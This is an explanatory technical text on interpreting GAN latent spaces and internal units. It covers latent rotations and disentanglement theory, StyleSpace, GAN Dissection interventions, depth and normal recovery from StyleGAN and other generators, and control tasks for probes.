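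Pasquini and colleagues' experiments with AC-GANs show why the search has to stay near a random code. If the search can move far enough away, a generator conditioned on one class can produce something else entirely, and f would be correct not to assign the intended label. The second classifier gives some protection, but it can also be wrong, and *AT-GAN* points out that an image may be unrealistic even when this classifier gives it the intended label. Song and colleagues' method therefore needs people to check the results.

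Without that check, a search for disagreements between the intended label and the classifier's label will also find the generator's mistakes, which can easily outnumber the classifier's. Suppose an AC-GAN generates the wrong digit in 1% of its images and the classifier mislabels 0.1% of digits. In 10,000 random images, the two labels will differ about 110 times, and about 100 of those cases will be generator errors.

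Song and colleagues also added a small, trainable layer of noise to the generated image. This makes the search more powerful, but the resulting image may be one the generator can't produce. An ordinary attack that adds a faint pattern to a photograph is a special case of this method, with the photograph in place of the generator's output. If the classifier fails only when the noise is present, the search has not found a latent code that causes the failure by itself.

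## What latent exploration shows about the internal representation

Most of the probes described so far supply a latent code and examine the resulting image, but a claim about the internal representation concerns the computation in between. Paths and searches show how a generator arranges its images in latent space, which random samples do not, but none of these methods shows how the network computes each image. To find out how a generator produces an image of a tree, an investigator has to examine its activations and change them.

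### Rotating the latent space

Suppose that a generator G takes codes from a standard Gaussian, and let R be a rotation. Define a second generator by

$$G'(z) = G(Rz)$$

Applying a rotation R to the latent codes of a generator G gives a second generator, $G'(z) = G(Rz)$. The density of a standard Gaussian depends only on the distance from the origin, so Rz has the same distribution as z. The two generators therefore have the same range and the same generated distribution. Apart from sampling error, they get the same FID, recall and birthday test result. Their Jacobians also have the same singular values at corresponding codes, because $J_{G'}(z) = J_G(Rz)R$ and multiplying by a rotation leaves singular values unchanged.

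Two generators can produce the same distribution of images even if their coordinates have different effects. Suppose a generator G takes two numbers drawn from a standard Gaussian, where $z_1$ controls the smile and $z_2$ controls hair length. Let $G'(z) = G(Rz)$, where R is a rotation by 45 degrees. The smile in G′ depends on $(z_1 - z_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and hair length on $(z_1 + z_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so changing either number changes both attributes. Rotation doesn't change the Gaussian, so both generators produce the same distribution of images. Good samples are therefore not evidence that a generator has a coordinate for smiling.

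The rotation keeps straight latent directions straight. If adding d to a code produces a smile in G, adding $R^{-1}d$ does so in G′. But other changes of coordinates would bend these directions. For example, we could rotate each two-number code by an angle that grows with its distance from the origin. Each circle around the origin maps onto itself, so the Gaussian stays the same, but straight lines become curves. Two generators could therefore produce the same distribution of images even if only one has a straight smile direction.

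Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a general version of this result. A representation is disentangled, roughly speaking, if changing one underlying factor, such as hair length, changes only one of its coordinates. They showed that for any prior on z with a density and at least two independent coordinates, there are infinitely many invertible functions f such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere. Whether z or f(z) produced the images cannot be determined from the images alone, so a representation learned only from them cannot be disentangled with respect to both.

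Researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets of simple images with known factors of variation. They compared six methods designed to encourage disentanglement, each at six strengths and with 50 random seeds. The seed and the strength seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and there seemed to be no way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. All the models were variational autoencoders, so these results may not carry over to GANs.

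The theorem does not rule out disentanglement in practice. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem ignores any structure real data may have, and that a model may naturally settle on one solution rather than another. The theorem also covers only what a method can learn from unlabelled images. Afterwards, someone with the trained generator can change one coordinate at a time and see whether the generator behaves like G or G′.

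### Why StyleGAN can favour some axes

StyleGAN's architecture does not favour any set of axes in the input space Z. The first layer of the mapping network multiplies the code z by a matrix A, and since A(Rz) = (AR)z, rotating the code by R has the same effect as replacing A with AR. In StyleGAN2's synthesis network, by contrast, a learned transformation turns the mapping network's output w into style parameters that each scale one feature channel. The network then applies a nonlinear function to each activation separately. Rotating the channels into one another would change the result, so single channels can have distinct roles.

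In *StyleSpace Analysis*, Wu, Lischinski and Shechtman (2020) call the space of these parameters StyleSpace. To compare it with Z and W, they generated 500,000 faces, labelled them with classifiers for facial attributes, and kept the clearest examples of 31 attributes. They then trained models to predict the attributes from the latent vectors. In the table, disentanglement is high if each coordinate is informative about at most one attribute, and completeness is high if each attribute depends on at most one coordinate. Both scores have a maximum of 1.

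| Space | Disentanglement | Completeness | Accuracy of the predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.72 |
| W | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.97 |
| StyleSpace | 0.75 | 0.87 | 0.99 |

W and StyleSpace allow almost equally accurate predictions, so they differ mainly in how they arrange the information. Wu and colleagues explain that one coordinate of W affects the style parameters of a whole layer, while one coordinate of StyleSpace affects a single channel.

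Changing the channels one at a time showed that, of the 6,048 StyleSpace channels that act on feature maps in the face model, 1,871 consistently affected one region of the image, such as the hair or the mouth. Separate channels controlled whether an ear was visible, what shape it had, and whether it had an earring. StyleGAN2 had no labels for any of these features, so architecture and training can evidently favour useful axes without supervision.

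Experiments by Karras and colleagues also suggest that training can make attributes easier to separate linearly when the architecture allows it. On their separability score, where 1 is perfect, a StyleGAN without a mapping network scored 9.88. With mapping networks of one, two and eight layers, the scores in W were 6.81, 6.25 and 3.79. But better images do not guarantee a better-organised latent space. Adding a mapping network to the older generator improved its FID from 5.25 to 4.87, even though it made attributes much harder to separate in Z.

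Karras and colleagues also trained two versions of StyleGAN. The first received one code for each training image. The second received two codes for 90% of its images, one controlling the layers up to a random point and the other controlling the rest. Their FIDs on ordinary samples were nearly equal, at 4.42 and 4.40. With four codes at once, FID rose to 17.41 for the first version but only 9.03 for the second. The layers of the second version evidently depended less on receiving matching codes, which ordinary samples could not have revealed.

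### Codes from an untrained generator

Structure among latent codes does not always come from training. Two images of a handwritten 7 share many pixels, so inversion might give them similar codes in almost any smooth generator. In *Generator Reversal*, Kilcher, Lucchi and Hofmann (2017) therefore compared a trained GAN with a generator with random weights. They used gradient descent to find codes for 1,024 MNIST digits in each, then plotted the codes in two dimensions with t-SNE, coloured by digit.

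In the trained generator, the codes clustered by digit, although training had not used the labels. The ratio of distances between clusters to distances within them was 1.9, compared with 0.1 for the untrained generator. If the ratio divides the distance between the average codes of two digits by the distance between two codes for the same digit, randomly assigned labels would also give about 0.1, because with about 102 examples of each digit the expected ratio is about $1/\sqrt{102}$, or 0.099.

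The control makes it unlikely that the clusters came only from the similarity of the digits, the search procedure or the plotting method, since all three were the same for both generators. It does not show that any layer represents 7 as a category. The comparison may also exaggerate the effect of training, because each search started from a random code. If many different codes in the untrained generator fit a digit about equally well, the search could stop near its starting point and leave the codes scattered. Repeating the search for each digit from several starting points would show how much of the scatter comes from the search.

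Kilcher and colleagues also found that generators with random weights could reproduce images. After five steps of the search, the general outline was already recognisable. A good reconstruction is therefore weak evidence of learning unless an untrained generator with the same architecture does clearly worse, as Abdal and colleagues found with StyleGAN.

### Matching units to objects

In *GAN Dissection*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2018) examined the activations inside Progressive GANs trained on scenes such as churches, kitchens and bedrooms. As in layer inversion, they split the generator into early and later layers and studied the features r that pass between them. The later layers compute the image from r alone, so r must contain enough information to determine whether the image has a tree. They asked how r encodes the tree, and whether a few units account for it. A unit is one channel of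 a layer, which gives a small map of activations across the image.

To match units to objects, they enlarged each unit's map to the size of the image and marked the pixels where its activation exceeded a threshold. A segmentation network marked the pixels that belonged to each class of object. They then calculated the intersection over union,

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{u,c} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cap S_c|}{\mathbb{E}_z\,|A_u \cup S_c|}$$

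where $A_u$ is the set of pixels marked for unit u and $S_c$ is the set labelled as class c. One unit in a dining-room generator matched tables with an IoU of 0.34, which means that if the two areas are equally large, about half of each overlaps the other. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not simply responding to one texture. In the same layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables.

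What a unit matched depended on its layer. In a generator of living-room images, almost no units in the first layer matched objects. Units that matched objects and their parts were mainly in layers 4 to 7, and units from layer 10 onwards mostly matched materials, edges and colours.

The rule for counting a match was lenient, requiring an IoU above 0.05 and agreement on more than 75% of pixels. An unrelated unit and object that each cover 10% of the image would pass, because on average they overlap on 1% of the image and together cover 19%, which gives an IoU of 0.053 and agreement on 82% of pixels. Chance is unlikely to explain all the matches, because the first layer had so few and the number of matching units rose during training. Even so, counting matches in an untrained generator would show how many to expect without learning.

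### Removing trees and adding doors

A unit can match trees without helping to draw them. It might respond to the ground beneath trees, for instance, or later layers might ignore it. To find out which units matter, Bau and colleagues changed the activations and ran the later layers again. They removed a set of units U by setting its activations to zero, and inserted it by setting them to the values typical of places where the object appears. They measured the average causal effect,

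$$\delta_{U\to c} = \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_i)] - \mathbb{E}[s_c(x_a)]$$

where $x_i$ is the image after insertion, $x_a$ is the image after removal, and $s_c$ measures how much of class c the segmentation network finds. Testing every possible set would take too long, so they gave each unit a weight between 0 and 1, adjusted the weights to increase the effect while keeping them small, and usually kept the 20 units with the largest weights.

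In church scenes, removing more of the tree units, which were the same for every image, removed more of the trees and left the buildings intact. In conference rooms, removing one set of 20 units eliminated most of the people, and other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Removing the units for tables and chairs made them smaller or sparser but rarely eliminated them. Bau and colleagues suggest that chairs define a conference room, so the generator has learned to include them almost every time. Windows were similarly hard to remove from bedrooms.

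Adding doors showed that a unit's effect depends on its surroundings. When the researchers activated 20 door units at a point on a building in a church scene, a door often appeared, with a size, colour and orientation that suited the building. The same change in the sky or on a tree produced no door. When they traced the change through the later layers, it had a larger effect near buildings than near trees and sky. The door units make a door more likely, but other features determine whether and how the later layers draw it.

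Bau and colleagues also used the method to repair images. People looked at the images that activated each unit most strongly and identified 20 of the 512 units as associated with visible defects. On images selected for strongly activating these 20 units, setting the units to zero improved FID from 43.16 to 27.14, while removing 20 random units left it at 43.17. Human judges preferred the repaired images to the originals 72.4% of the time, compared with 49.9% for random removals. The improvement for ordinary samples would depend on how often the defective units are active.

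### What the intervention proves

These interventions support a causal claim because they change only the activations of the chosen units and keep the latent code, the network's weights and the layer's other features the same. If the trees disappear, that change must have caused it. A correlation over random images cannot establish this, because many features vary together from one image to the next.

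However, the average causal effect combines the results of two tests, insertion and removal. Suppose that doors cover 2% of the original images, 6% after insertion and still 2% after removal. The effect is then four percentage points, although removal changed nothing. In this case, the units can produce doors but are not necessary for the doors that the generator normally draws. To show that the generator normally relies on certain units, an investigator needs the removal result separately.

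A failed removal is harder to interpret. If 512 units contributed equally to drawing a chair, setting 20 of them to zero would remove only about 4% of their combined contribution. The chair would still appear, even though the generator had a clear representation of it spread over many units. This could explain why chairs remained in the conference rooms just as well as the idea that such rooms always have chairs. Removing larger sets of units, or a direction that combines all of them, would help distinguish the two explanations.

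A successful removal can also be misleading, because zero may be an abnormal value for a unit. The later layers would then receive features unlike those in training, and the object might vanish as a side effect. The results for random units make this explanation unlikely, as does the fact that the buildings remained. Replacing the activations with values from similar images without trees would be a less disruptive test.

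The method can identify only concepts for which the segmentation network has a label. Human annotators checked 512 units from a living-room generator and agreed on a description for 201. The method confidently labeled 154 of these, and most raters accepted 149 of the labels. It missed the other 47, including one that marked white bars at the top and bottom of the image. The segmentation network can also mislabel unrealistic images. In distorted bedrooms from a WGAN-GP, some units appeared to match sky or buildings, and these matches disappeared when the researchers excluded units associated with poor images.

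Because the same network guides the choice of units and scores the result, a search could in principle find a change that makes trees unrecognisable to the network but not to people. Viewers can check for this by looking at the edited images.

### Depth and surface normals

A generator might also represent properties that aren't objects, such as the distance to each surface. In *StyleGAN knows Normal, Depth, Albedo, and More*, Bhattad, McKee and Hoiem (2023) searched for five kinds of map in a StyleGAN trained on bedrooms. A depth map gives the distance at each pixel, and a map of surface normals gives the direction each surface faces. An albedo map gives each surface's own colour, a shading map gives the effect of light on it, and a segmentation map marks an object. The generator's training data contained no such maps.

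They kept the generator's weights fixed and looked for one offset for each kind of map. Added to the code of any bedroom in W+, the offset should turn the picture of the room into the map for the same room:

$$d_c^* = \arg\min_{d_c}\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\|G(w^+ + d_c) - P_c(G(w^+))\big\|_1$$

Here $P_c$ is a separate network that estimates the map from the picture. The search typically used about 2,000 generated scenes, though 200 were often enough. It resembles the search for a latent direction that adds a smile, but it produces a different kind of image.

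The maps followed the layout of each room but were less sharp than those from specialised networks. Nobody knows the true depth of a generated bedroom, so Bhattad and colleagues compared the maps with a reference network's estimates. For depth, StyleGAN's average error was 0.102, lower than the best competing network's 0.124, but the comparison favours StyleGAN because the researchers had fitted its offset to the same reference network. StyleGAN had the same kind of advantage for normals, but its error was 0.083, against about 0.050 for the competitors.

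Two results are harder to attribute to imitation of the reference networks. First, the albedo and shading offsets came from separate searches, yet in the examples, multiplying the two maps reproduced the original picture more closely than multiplying the reference method's own maps did. Second, the normals changed little when another offset altered the lighting. The surfaces should have stayed the same, but the specialised networks' estimates for the relit pictures changed by about 8 degrees on average. This suggests that StyleGAN keeps lighting and surface direction partly separate, although its normals could be stable and still be inaccurate.

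As a control, Bhattad and colleagues searched for an offset that would swap the left and right halves of every picture, and did not find one. They infer that StyleGAN is not a general image-processing machine. But swapping halves is unusually hard for this architecture, because a style parameter scales a whole feature map by the same amount and cannot directly move its contents. Depth, by contrast, can be calculated largely from nearby pixels. A stronger control would be to search for an arbitrary local transformation, such as assigning a random colour to each kind of texture, or to repeat the search for depth in a generator with random weights.

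### Comparisons across generators

Du, Kolkin and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Models*, extended the search to several kinds of generator, using low-rank adaptation (LoRA). This method leaves the original weight matrix W in place and adds the product of two much smaller matrices, so that a layer with input a computes

$$o = Wa + W_uW_la$$

The researchers trained only the added matrices, one set for each property. In the GANs, they modified the layers that turn w into style parameters. The table gives the average error of the normals, measured against another network's estimates, and the researchers' own judgment of how well they recovered normals and depth. VQGAN generates images piece by piece.

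| Generator | Training images | Error of normals | Normals | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | Bedrooms | 13.9° | Good | Good |
| StyleGAN2 | Faces | 16.9° | Good | Partial |
| StyleGAN-XL | Faces | 15.3° | Good | Partial |
| StyleGAN-XL | ImageNet | 24.1° | Failed | Failed |
| VQGAN | Faces | 20.0° | Partial | Partial |
| Stable Diffusion, one step | Varied | 16.6° | Good | Good |

Depth and surface direction can therefore be recovered from generators with quite different designs. Du and colleagues also claim that better generators give better maps. Among the three face models, those with better FID had more accurate normals, but the order was reversed for shading, with errors of 0.0106 for VQGAN, 0.0110 for StyleGAN2 and 0.0125 for StyleGAN-XL. Three models are too few to establish a general relation, especially since they also differ in architecture.

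The researchers attribute the failure on ImageNet to StyleGAN-XL's unrealistic images. But StyleGAN-XL has a very low FID on ImageNet, so a low FID evidently does not guarantee that this method will work. Perhaps one small modification cannot cover scenes as varied as ImageNet's, or perhaps the model's images look worse than one would expect from its FID.

### Whether the probe did the work

Another network may be able to calculate depth from a generator's features even if those features don't represent depth in any simple form. Liu (2026), in *Probing the Latent World*, calls a version of this the attribution problem. If a trained component attached to a model gives a good result, that result may be due to the component's own parameters. The concern applies more to LoRA than to a fixed offset. Du and colleagues trained about 140,000 added parameters for StyleGAN2, whereas an offset in W+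 has at most 9,216 numbers and is the same for every scene.

Liu froze a video encoder so that it could not adapt to the probe, then assigned each of its output vectors to one of eight learned symbols. The symbols occurred in different proportions for different kinds of action. Because the encoder was frozen, Liu attributes the symbols entirely to what it had learned. But a frozen encoder with random weights would also give different outputs for different videos. Liu compared the results with Gaussian noise to guard against statistical accidents, but attributing them to the encoder's training would also require a comparison with an untrained encoder.

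Du and colleagues ran this control only on Stable Diffusion. They gave its main network random weights, trained the same LoRA modules, and could not recover the surface normals, so the added parameters alone were not enough. Without the same test on StyleGAN, we don't know how much of its result depends on training.

Another control keeps the trained model and changes the labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, developed it for language models, where probes predict properties such as a word's part of speech. They trained the same kind of probe to predict randomly assigned labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) gives the resulting measure as

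$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

A probe that scores 95% on real labels and 90% on random ones has a selectivity of only five percentage points, so much of its accuracy could come from memorisation. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks at predicting parts of speech, and about as accurate.

The control labels must preserve any shortcut that a probe could exploit. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested whether the internal states of language models predict later success. A probe could do well by learning that success is more common at certain positions in the text, so one control shuffled the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes outperformed this control. The equivalent for GANs would be to shuffle the segmentation maps among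 generated images. The shuffled maps would still tend to place beds in the lower half, but they would not show where the bed is in each image. A unit that matched the shuffled maps as well as the correct ones would be responding to the typical position of beds rather than to the beds themselves.

Several papers criticise selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on the control task fell substantially when the language model had random weights, so that accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) questions penalising a probe for memorising, and recommends more complex probes to avoid underestimating what a model has learned. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that random labels do not suit every task. It instead uses a single linear layer and test words that did not appear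 in the probe's training data.

The argument for complex probes is weaker for a generator, because a sufficiently powerful probe could copy the generator's remaining layers, produce the image and run a depth estimator on it. Such a probe would succeed at every layer, however that layer was organised, so a probe of a generator is informative only if its capacity is limited. Du and colleagues recovered surface normals from Stable Diffusion with an average error of 20.3 degrees using LoRA and 28.5 degrees using a linear probe, after training on 4,000 images. They take this gap as a sign that the information is distributed throughout the network, but LoRA's greater capacity could also explain part of it.

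A simple probe that passes all these controls may still detect information that the generator does not use. Du and colleagues acknowledge that it remains unclear how generators use depth and the other properties to make an image. Bhattad and colleagues' offset changes the computation, but it makes the generator produce a depth map instead of its usual image. A more direct test would find features that predict a wall's depth during ordinary generation and change them to increase the predicted depth. If the generator then draws a deeper room, with the furniture and shadows adjusted to match, those features help determine the room's geometry. If the image stays the same, the features correlate with depth but the later layers do not use them.
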